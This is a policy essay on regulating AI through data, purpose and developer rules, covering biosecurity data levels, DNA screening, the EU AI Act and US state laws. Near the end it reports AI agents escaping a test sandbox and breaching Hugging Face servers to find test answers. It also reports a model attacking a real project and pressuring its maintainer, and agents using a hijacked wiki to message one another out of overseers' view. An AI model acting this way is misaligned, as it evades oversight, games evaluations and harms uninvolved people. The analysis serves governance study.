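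Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise depression from voice recordings that patients gave for research. It anonymises the model and passes it to an insurer, which runs it on callers who want a quote. The model reveals nothing about the patients, so they lose nothing. The callers may pay more or be refused cover, though they were never in the training data and had no say in how the hospital used it. Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, the hospital would have to state the model's purpose before training, and anyone who later obtained the model could use it only for that purpose, even if it contained no personal data.

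Like Nissenbaum, they are concerned with the power a model gives its holder as well as the harm it later does. Whoever has the depression model can learn something intimate about anybody whose voice they can record. A rule about the model could let a regulator act when the insurer acquires it, before the insurer turns anyone away.

Existing law might stop the insurer without a new rule, because the insurer already needs a lawful basis to analyse its callers' voices and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. But a regulator would first have to discover the practice, and callers might never learn why their quote was so high. A stated purpose passed on with the model would at least give the insurer a clear warning and make the hospital think about whom it supplies.

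The proposal fits that model well because the model does one thing. But Claude or GPT can write a sympathetic letter, assess a job application and look for a flaw in a web server. If the developer states the purpose as "answering users' requests", every use is compatible with it and the limit rules nothing out. If the developer has to list particular purposes instead, it will either write a very long list or ban many harmless uses it did not think of, such as composing a crossword.

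The EDPB has had the same difficulty. In its 2024 opinion, it left regulators to assess whether purposes are compatible, and Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* notes that the opinion did not address models whose final use is undecided. In the 2026 draft, the EDPB recommends that developers of such models describe the objective of development, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific and whether the model is for internal or external use. "A commercial model for outside customers" would describe nearly every frontier model on sale, so it tells people something about who is using their data but excludes very little.

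A more workable version would attach the purpose to each product built on a general-purpose model. A company that adapts Claude to summarise medical notes would state that purpose and could not sell the same product to insurers for screening. That company is also best placed to check how customers use the product. But an insurer could still build its own screening product on the underlying model, so preventing this would require a rule against that use.

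For frontier risk, the proposal would help mainly with narrow models with an obvious dangerous reuse. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company reported that they had reversed a model designed to avoid toxic molecules so that it looked for them instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. A purpose limit would forbid anyone who obtained such a model from using it that way, and might allow the authorities to step in before anybody made a weapon. It would not deter someone who already intended to commit a much more serious crime, and it would not cover harm that a model caused while being used for the purpose its developer stated.

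## Biological data: restricting information that is dangerous in itself

Copyright and privacy law restrict data to protect the people who wrote it or are described in it. Some biologists want to restrict a small amount of data because of what an AI model could learn from it. A laboratory might measure how well different versions of a virus infect human cells, own all the results, and violate no one's rights. A model trained on enough of these results could still help someone design a more dangerous virus.

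### What biological models learn from

Developers train biological models on sequences, the strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA or proteins, much as they train language models on text. The training program hides part of a sequence and adjusts the model until it guesses the missing part well. The model can then often predict which mutations will damage a protein, which helps vaccine developers and might also help people who want to cause harm. These models are much smaller than chatbots, and developers usually publish the weights.

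A rule on access to dangerous biological data can target danger more closely than copyright does, because who owns a book doesn't affect what a model learns from it. A biosecurity official would identify an ability that should not be widely available, work out which data teach it, and restrict access to those data. This depends on knowing which data give a model which abilities. If the official chooses the data well, nearly every breach of the rule also adds to the danger.

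### Biosecurity data levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposes graded access to new data about pathogens, with five levels. A companion paper by several of the same researchers, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes the levels in more detail. The levels' names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

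| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed access, with logs of who took what |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, such as which species they infect | Proof of identity |
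| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What makes altered versions of potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | Screening in advance |

The vast majority of biological data would fall in BDL-0 and stay open. At the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", a locked-down computer system that holds the data. They would send in their code and take out only results that someone had checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through the OpenSAFELY service, though they don't use it to train large AI models.

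The scheme combines rules on use with rules on origin. At BDL-3, an official asks who wants the data and what for, which is a rule on use, but anyone who got the data without permission would hold something of unlawful origin. The weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data could not leave the secure system, so the restriction also passes from the data to the model. This resembles taint, except that the restriction passes on because the data is dangerous, even if everyone has obeyed the law.

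Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting any, a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants, unlike most American rules on risky research. They would cover only new data, and officials would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

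### Support and objections

So far the idea has more visible support among researchers than among governments. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. According to the companion paper, they endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI, which need not mean these five levels. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biosecurity, also treats governing biological data as part of prevention.

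American policy still concentrates on laboratory work. In July 2026 the White House stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. A group from several agencies will monitor AI in biology. If Congress does not regulate biological data, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that funders such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) write the first rules, as the NIH did for genetic engineering in the 1970s.

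Supporters of open science mainly object that restrictions would slow work against disease. Chinese scientists released the first genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work within days. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia scientist who broadly likes the proposal, considers how it would have worked in those weeks. The exception for outbreaks only partly answers the objection. It would help once officials knew they had a serious outbreak, but in the first days they knew only of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. The vaccine developers also relied on years of published research on related coronaviruses, which an exception made in 2020 could not have opened up any earlier.

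Controls would also take money and time. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) questions who in a university laboratory would have an incentive to run them. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that secure systems with enough computing power for AI are expensive, and want Congress to pay for them. They note that NIH committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, so their own scheme includes deadlines and appeals.

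Many virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* were sceptical of both the near-term risks and the near-term benefits of biological AI tools, though they expected their views to change as the technology matured. Their doubts about chatbots concerned older models and are probably out of date, but their doubts about specialised tools are harder to dismiss, because making a working virus still takes much more than a correct prediction about it.

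### Filtering the training data of language models

Data controls can work only if a model that never sees certain data lacks the matching ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of this in language models. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models got all the text, while for others they first removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons.

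A program searched every document for suspicious terms. In the strictest version, it discarded any document with at least two of them, which removed about 8 percent of the main training text. In a milder version, a small AI model checked the suspicious documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

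The researchers could not responsibly test whether a model would help to make a weapon, so they used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics. They found that a model could score 46 percent just by choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped questions that other models had guessed correctly from the answer choices alone. In a second test, the model judged each answer separately so that it could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, while their general knowledge and common sense seemed unharmed.

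The effect also held up fairly well when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on related scientific papers. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which is over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. But that is only about 0.05 percent of the amount of text used in the original training, so the safeguard is still weak in absolute terms.

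Filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied to them. Given a passage containing the answer, they answered about as well as unfiltered models. Leaving a published paper out of the training data may therefore do little to make a frontier model safer if the model can search the web. The tests also used quiz questions and small models that were well behind others of their size. Filtering may not keep a frontier model ignorant so easily, because it can work out more from what it does know.

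### Evo 2 and the protein models

Evo 2 is a model of genomes, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners. Its developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across all forms of life, but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, as the developers intended.

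Evo 2's weights are public, so others could test how long the gap would last. A group that included several of the people behind the data levels trained the model further on human viruses and found that some of its predictions about them improved. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined the same exclusion and also gave reasons to doubt that it would last. But neither group had a version of Evo 2 trained without the exclusion, so they could not measure how much ability it had removed.

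In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved that problem by training both versions themselves. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Oxford and other institutions, built protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some trained with viral proteins and some without. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much for viral proteins. The effect of filtering was therefore largely limited to viral proteins and was stronger in larger models, though filtering made almost no difference for some virus families.

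Further training on the missing kind of data restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model this took only about $80 of computing. On this evidence, filtering a small biological model mainly stops people who lack the data or the skill to train it further. This matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish weights, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes.

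### Why the data must be scarce

The experiments suggest that the cost of computing offers little protection, so the main obstacle is obtaining the data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the test questions and papers they used had cost more than $200,000 to assemble, far more than the computing needed to train on them. Truly dangerous data might be even harder to obtain. A filter and an access rule are therefore both needed, the first to keep the ability out of the published model and the second to keep others from putting it back.

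Access rules cannot do this for data that is already public. Viral genomes sit in open databases, and thousands of people have copies. Even restricted data gets harder to protect as more people hold it. Suppose each laboratory with a copy has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in any year. If *n* laboratories hold copies, the chance of at least one leak that year is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

or about 10 percent for ten laboratories and 63 percent for a hundred. The 1 percent is invented, but any realistic figure favours a short list of holders. A leak is also permanent. This is why Bloomfield and colleagues leave existing data alone.

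The most sensitive new data are scarce because someone has to run experiments to get them. Scientists can use a sequence to see what a virus is made of, but they learn what it does from measurements in cells or animals. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies report, good datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

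That scarcity might not last. Automated laboratories could make experiments cheaper, and a country without similar rules could publish its results. Models might also learn to infer what a virus does from its genetic sequence, and sequences are plentiful. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict some properties of viruses from sequences alone, and that they would need to revise their levels if such predictions worked widely. The scheme could then restrict data that scientists need without keeping much from anyone else.

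### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Governments can also intervene later, when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialised companies. Under DNA synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, a person checks who the customer is and why they want it. The supplier may then fill an order from a vaccine researcher with a suitable laboratory, but should refuse an unknown buyer who gives no explanation.

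On 5 November 2026, the United States replaced its 2024 framework for synthetic DNA with stricter rules. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders with software tested by NIST, the federal standards agency. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the laboratory, must not run a job until approved software has cleared it. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

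The policy sets a use rule for suppliers and something closer to a provenance rule for laboratories. A university that buys even harmless DNA from an uncertified supplier breaks the policy, however good its reasons. It could lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against the whole institution. That loss would far outweigh any saving on DNA, so even a small chance of detection should deter a research university.

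The policy does not cover privately funded companies or individuals, so a supplier that serves only them can skip the checks and charge less. *New US Rules on Synthetic DNA* (Wang, 2026), a report in Chinese, quotes several biologists who welcome the policy but see gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that older benchtop machines remain in use and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

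Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening beyond federally funded science. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as introduced on 31 August and still in committee. Mandatory screening has unusually wide support. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make DNA signed a letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

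The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* says the act would introduce common rules on screening and reporting for certain high-risk products, including benchtop machines, where member states now have differing rules or none. It was still a proposal in June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Bridging the gap* (2026). The United Kingdom's October 2024 guidance asks suppliers to screen customers and orders but is not legally binding. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may still lead foreign suppliers to screen, because they want American customers.

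### What each check can catch

Screening orders works regardless of where a customer's knowledge came from, because the supplier sees the same order whether the customer used a stolen model, a distilled one, an open-weight one that nobody can withdraw, or a library book. Data controls, by contrast, have no effect on a model already trained on public data, and they cannot stop an approved scientist from later turning to harmful work.

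Suppliers see only what people order, and their software may not recognise a dangerous sequence that is unlike anything on the list. AI design tools could make such sequences more common. SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype, puts a watermark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way for suppliers to be more confident about what they ship. A watermark could help a supplier trace a design to a responsible developer's model, but someone with bad intentions would probably choose a model that does not add one, so suppliers can infer little from a missing watermark.

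Controls on data take effect years earlier than screening and could keep a dangerous design from existing. But they burden every scientist who needs the data, nearly all of whom are harmless, while screening delays only the few whose orders match the list. For data that is already public, screening is more worthwhile, and a screening law that covered every American supplier would probably reduce the risk more than the data levels would. The levels make most sense for a few new datasets at BDL-3 and BDL-4, which few people need to access.

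Both approaches address misuse only in biology. Customer checks on DNA orders also give some protection against accidents, because an AI agent that tried to order DNA on its own initiative would face the same checks as a person. Cyberattacks have no similar checkpoint, because an attacker can send a program straight from a model to the target without buying anything from a supplier.

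## The EU AI Act: a law about uses that added duties for the most capable models

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a draft AI Act that sorted AI systems sold in Europe mainly by purpose. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and legislators had to decide what to do about a product that was not built for any particular purpose.

### Sorting systems by purpose

The original proposal dealt with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. The law's requirements for a system depend mostly on its "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk.

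| Level of risk | Examples | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school | Bans the practice |
| High | Sorting CVs, marking exams, credit scoring, safety parts of surgical robots | Requires risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and checks before sale |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
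| Minimal or none | Spam filters, video games | Adds no duties |

The Act now bans nine practices. Apart from the ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping, these are essentially use rules.

Suppose a company in Porto sells software that reads and ranks written applications. The Act classifies the software as high-risk if the company sells it to employers for hiring, but imposes almost no duties on the company if it sells the software to a film festival for sorting entries, even though the chips, training data and weights can be identical.

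Regulating by use makes sense for the harms that legislators had in mind in 2021, because an unfair ranking harms a job applicant much more than a film-maker. But the list of high-risk uses covers areas such as schools, jobs, credit, policing and migration, and has no entry for a model that can help someone make a pathogen or break into a bank's network, since nobody advertises a product for those purposes.

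### Why general-purpose models did not fit

A teacher who asks a chatbot to mark pupils' essays is using it for a high-risk purpose that its developer may never have intended. Under the Act, whoever changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. In their history of legal definitions of AI for Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues take this example from Claire Boine and David Rolnick. They note that it is unclear whether the teacher or the school would have to produce the risk management documents for a model that neither built.

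Legislators could have made the developer responsible for every use instead. But a developer cannot predict every classroom or bank that will use its model. If it had to train a separate version for each high-risk use, the model would no longer be general-purpose.

The EU's institutions argued about this until the last minute. The European Parliament wanted all developers of such models to make public disclosures. National governments, worried about young European companies, preferred a code of conduct that the industry would largely run itself. The Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final 2024 law follows that approach.

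Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

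The original risk categories still apply to products built on these models. A bank that uses GPT to decide who gets a loan has a high-risk system, even if OpenAI has met its own duties for the model.

### The presumption at 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. Training compute is usually estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens (*C* = 6*ND*), so a model with 100 billion weights reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, almost four times the threshold. A developer can argue to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it is capable or influential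 enough.

That second power matters because the line misses some strong models. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its total is therefore roughly

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

or a third of the threshold, although it was among the best open-weight models of its time.

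Companies can also improve a model after its developer has finished with it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses research on cheap ways to do this. Most of the methods improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Further training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A start-up could therefore stay far below that limit while making a model considerably more capable or stopping it from refusing dangerous requests.

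Regulators use compute anyway, because developers know the figure before training and there is no reliable measure of danger.

### Dates and delays

The EU has applied the Act in stages, and in 2026 it postponed the rules on high-risk uses. Except for the row on older models, the table follows the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
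|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
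| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The amendments came in a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules on hiring and credit would have started to apply. One reason for the delay was that companies still had no technical standards to follow. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026. Raposo, a critic of the high-risk rules, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus only delayed the rules and left their excessive demands in place.

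Because of the delay, most of the original scheme does not yet apply, but the Commission can already enforce the duties on models, which were added late. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model, require fixes and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the European market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At the rate of its third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, more than its settlement with authors.

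### Uses or models

Legal scholars disagree about whether governments should regulate models at all. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that governments should generally regulate uses and consequences. Programs that predict loan repayment and programs that predict job performance raise similar questions about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover both. A general-purpose model might write both a children's story and a legal brief. Those uses share little except technical facts such as the model's size, and a rule based on such facts will be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

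Wang and colleagues also warn that companies redesign products to avoid technical definitions. When the EU regulated crops altered by one genetic technique, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops fell outside the rules but might be no safer. Nvidia similarly redesigned its chips for China to avoid technical definitions.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reply that use rules come too late for some of the worst risks. If a model acquires a tendency during training to deceive people, its customers are unlikely to notice and may be the ones it deceives. Rules for using the model responsibly would not help them much.

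Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute that rules on use are lighter. House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered in 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to opportunities or services such as jobs and loans. An employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

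Wang and colleagues concede a good deal in answering the point about deception. They accept rules on the technology itself as a last resort, if regulating uses is impractical, if the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the harm. They consider catastrophic misuse and loss of control possible grounds for such rules. This puts them closer to supporters of model rules on frontier risk than their general position suggests. Most of the disagreement concerns ordinary harms, such as unfair hiring, for which their case is stronger.

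Supporters of model rules point out that very few companies can build a frontier model. Williams and colleagues call these developers a sensible place to begin because they are well resourced and can take effective precautions. California's legislature took this approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

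In the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It was a large advance in mathematics and programming, and it performed better when it had more time to think, which uses more computing power after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. Training compute therefore became a worse measure of a model's ability just as legislators were starting to rely on it.

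Training compute is also getting harder to count. Developers often restart failed training runs, and they use one model to write training material for another. A law has to specify whether the compute used in these ways counts toward the threshold, and a company near the threshold will choose the interpretation that suits it best.

The best defence of a compute threshold is that it only decides which models deserve closer scrutiny. Regulators can change the threshold or, in Europe, designate a model that falls below it. Frontier developers will probably exceed any of the current thresholds anyway. This defence works well for the largest models, but not for a small model that proves dangerous before a regulator notices it.

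### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer as a whole. In their example, a law would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI. They compare this with bank regulation because they think an AI company is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a medicine does not usually become more dangerous after it ships, but a failure inside a bank can make a sound financial product risky overnight.

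Some dangers have little to do with any one model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign agency might steal a training technique that is worth more than a model's weights. A developer might own a very capable agent that lacks information about pathogens and a much weaker model that can provide dangerous details about them. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but someone who could use both might do serious harm.

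A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Covering companies based on their spending removes that reason, because they are covered whatever they find.

Companies could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing the work among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and employment law already treat companies under common control as one, and that such a trick would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. They find it harder to address the possibility that cheap models from small companies become able to help with biological weapons. Strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement. They recommend making infrastructure more resilient but admit they have no very good answer.

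Regulating companies therefore seems best suited to accidents inside large developers. It does less about dangerous abilities that have already spread beyond them.

### Two tests that caused real intrusions

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed an accident of this kind. It had been testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

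According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release tests.

The other incident happened that month at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several companies. The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off when the model took hostile action against a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it frequently said that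 attacking would be harmful. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

A provenance rule would have prevented neither incident. A model trained entirely on licensed books could have broken into Hugging Face just as well.

Rules based on a user's purpose would not have worked either, because no customer was involved and both organisations were trying to find out how dangerous the models were, which most governments want them to do. The AI Act requires developers to attack and test models that pose systemic risk. The testing was both useful and dangerous, so a rule had to specify how to conduct it safely.

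A rule that covers only large AI companies would also not have covered the British incident, because a government institute, AISI, ran the test. Such a rule might have made Anthropic train the model differently, but AISI would still have been free to connect it to the internet.

### Whether the Act covers a developer's own use

Developers rely on their models long before they sell them. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and concludes that whether the Act applies during such a period "remains an open question".

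Much of the Act's text suggests that OpenAI's prototype was never a regulated model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Another provision excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, and a third exempts systems and models that serve only scientific research. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the gap in much the same way.

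However, the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. A developer that used its own model to rank job applicants in Dublin would have a high-risk system, even if the system was not for sale. This does not settle how the Act treats a model that only helps with research.

The preamble says that the duties on models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties may apply to some internal uses. If a model writes most of the code for its developer's next product, a lawyer could reasonably call that use essential. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, so the duty to notify can arise well before release.

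The Commission's guidelines treat the life of a model that eventually goes on sale as beginning with the main training run, so its developer probably has to manage the risks from then on. It is harder to apply the law to a model that never leaves the company. A developer might withhold a model because it is dangerous and so avoid the duties meant for such models.

Lawyers contest the Act's reach, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and have not settled whether it covered the July incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the incident but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in future. One possible ground for the duty is that the prototype acted together with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model outside the prototype's category.

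The AI Office has gone ahead anyway, and by late August it had sent requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to the Chinese commentary *EU Sends First Information Requests on General-Purpose AI Models* (Huxiu, 2026). In October Euronews reported that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because the documents they had volunteered were inadequate. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

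Even a clear duty to report would work only if the developer noticed the incident. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI later filed a report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm. It has no obvious deadline for cases where agents behave in unintended ways but do no measurable damage.

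### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of its frontier models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and it may not punish employees who warn of serious danger.

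The law applies to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later rounds of training. Its heaviest duties apply if the developer and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a developer to avoid those duties by splitting its business. The law resembles a compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan considered, in which a law uses a model to identify a company and then regulates the company's wider conduct.

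New York's RAISE Act also focuses on large frontier developers. They will have to publish safety frameworks, register with the state, and report incidents faster than California requires, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

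All three laws identify developers by training compute and revenue. A developer's duties are the same whether it pirated or licensed the novels it trained on, and whether customers use the model to plan holidays or to look for security flaws. The laws can therefore cover risks that arise before a company has any customers, but a small company that builds a dangerous model with little compute may have few duties or none.

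California's law would probably not have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might have disputed whether the incident met either condition. California's rules on stolen weights have a similar weakness, because they also require an injury.

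California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York's maximum for a first violation is the same. Anthropic earned that much in less than eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the size of the fine, *F*, is unlikely to deter a large company. Publicity, employees and auditors may deter it more, because they make it more likely that someone will find out when a company ignores its own framework. Under SB 53, California cannot make a developer withdraw a model, whereas the EU can.

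In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that the law go considerably further. It called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would shape the rules to its own advantage. A high revenue threshold would spare small competitors most of the cost, but the power to block training could still protect the companies that were ahead when it took effect.

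## Usage policies and openly released models

Laws on frontier developers mostly let them decide what customers may do with a model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can enforce those decisions, because every request passes through machines it controls. A developer gives up that control when it installs the model on a customer's systems or publishes the weights.

### How a provider polices use

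Customers accept a usage policy as part of their contract. The policies of the large American providers forbid writing malware, developing weapons and running scams, among other things. Providers usually penalize violations by closing the customer's account.

Before granting access, providers block countries they do not serve and may ask for a phone number or an identity document. In September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing companies, wherever they are based, that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Ordinary checks are easier to get past. The distillation campaigns, for example, used tens of thousands of false accounts.

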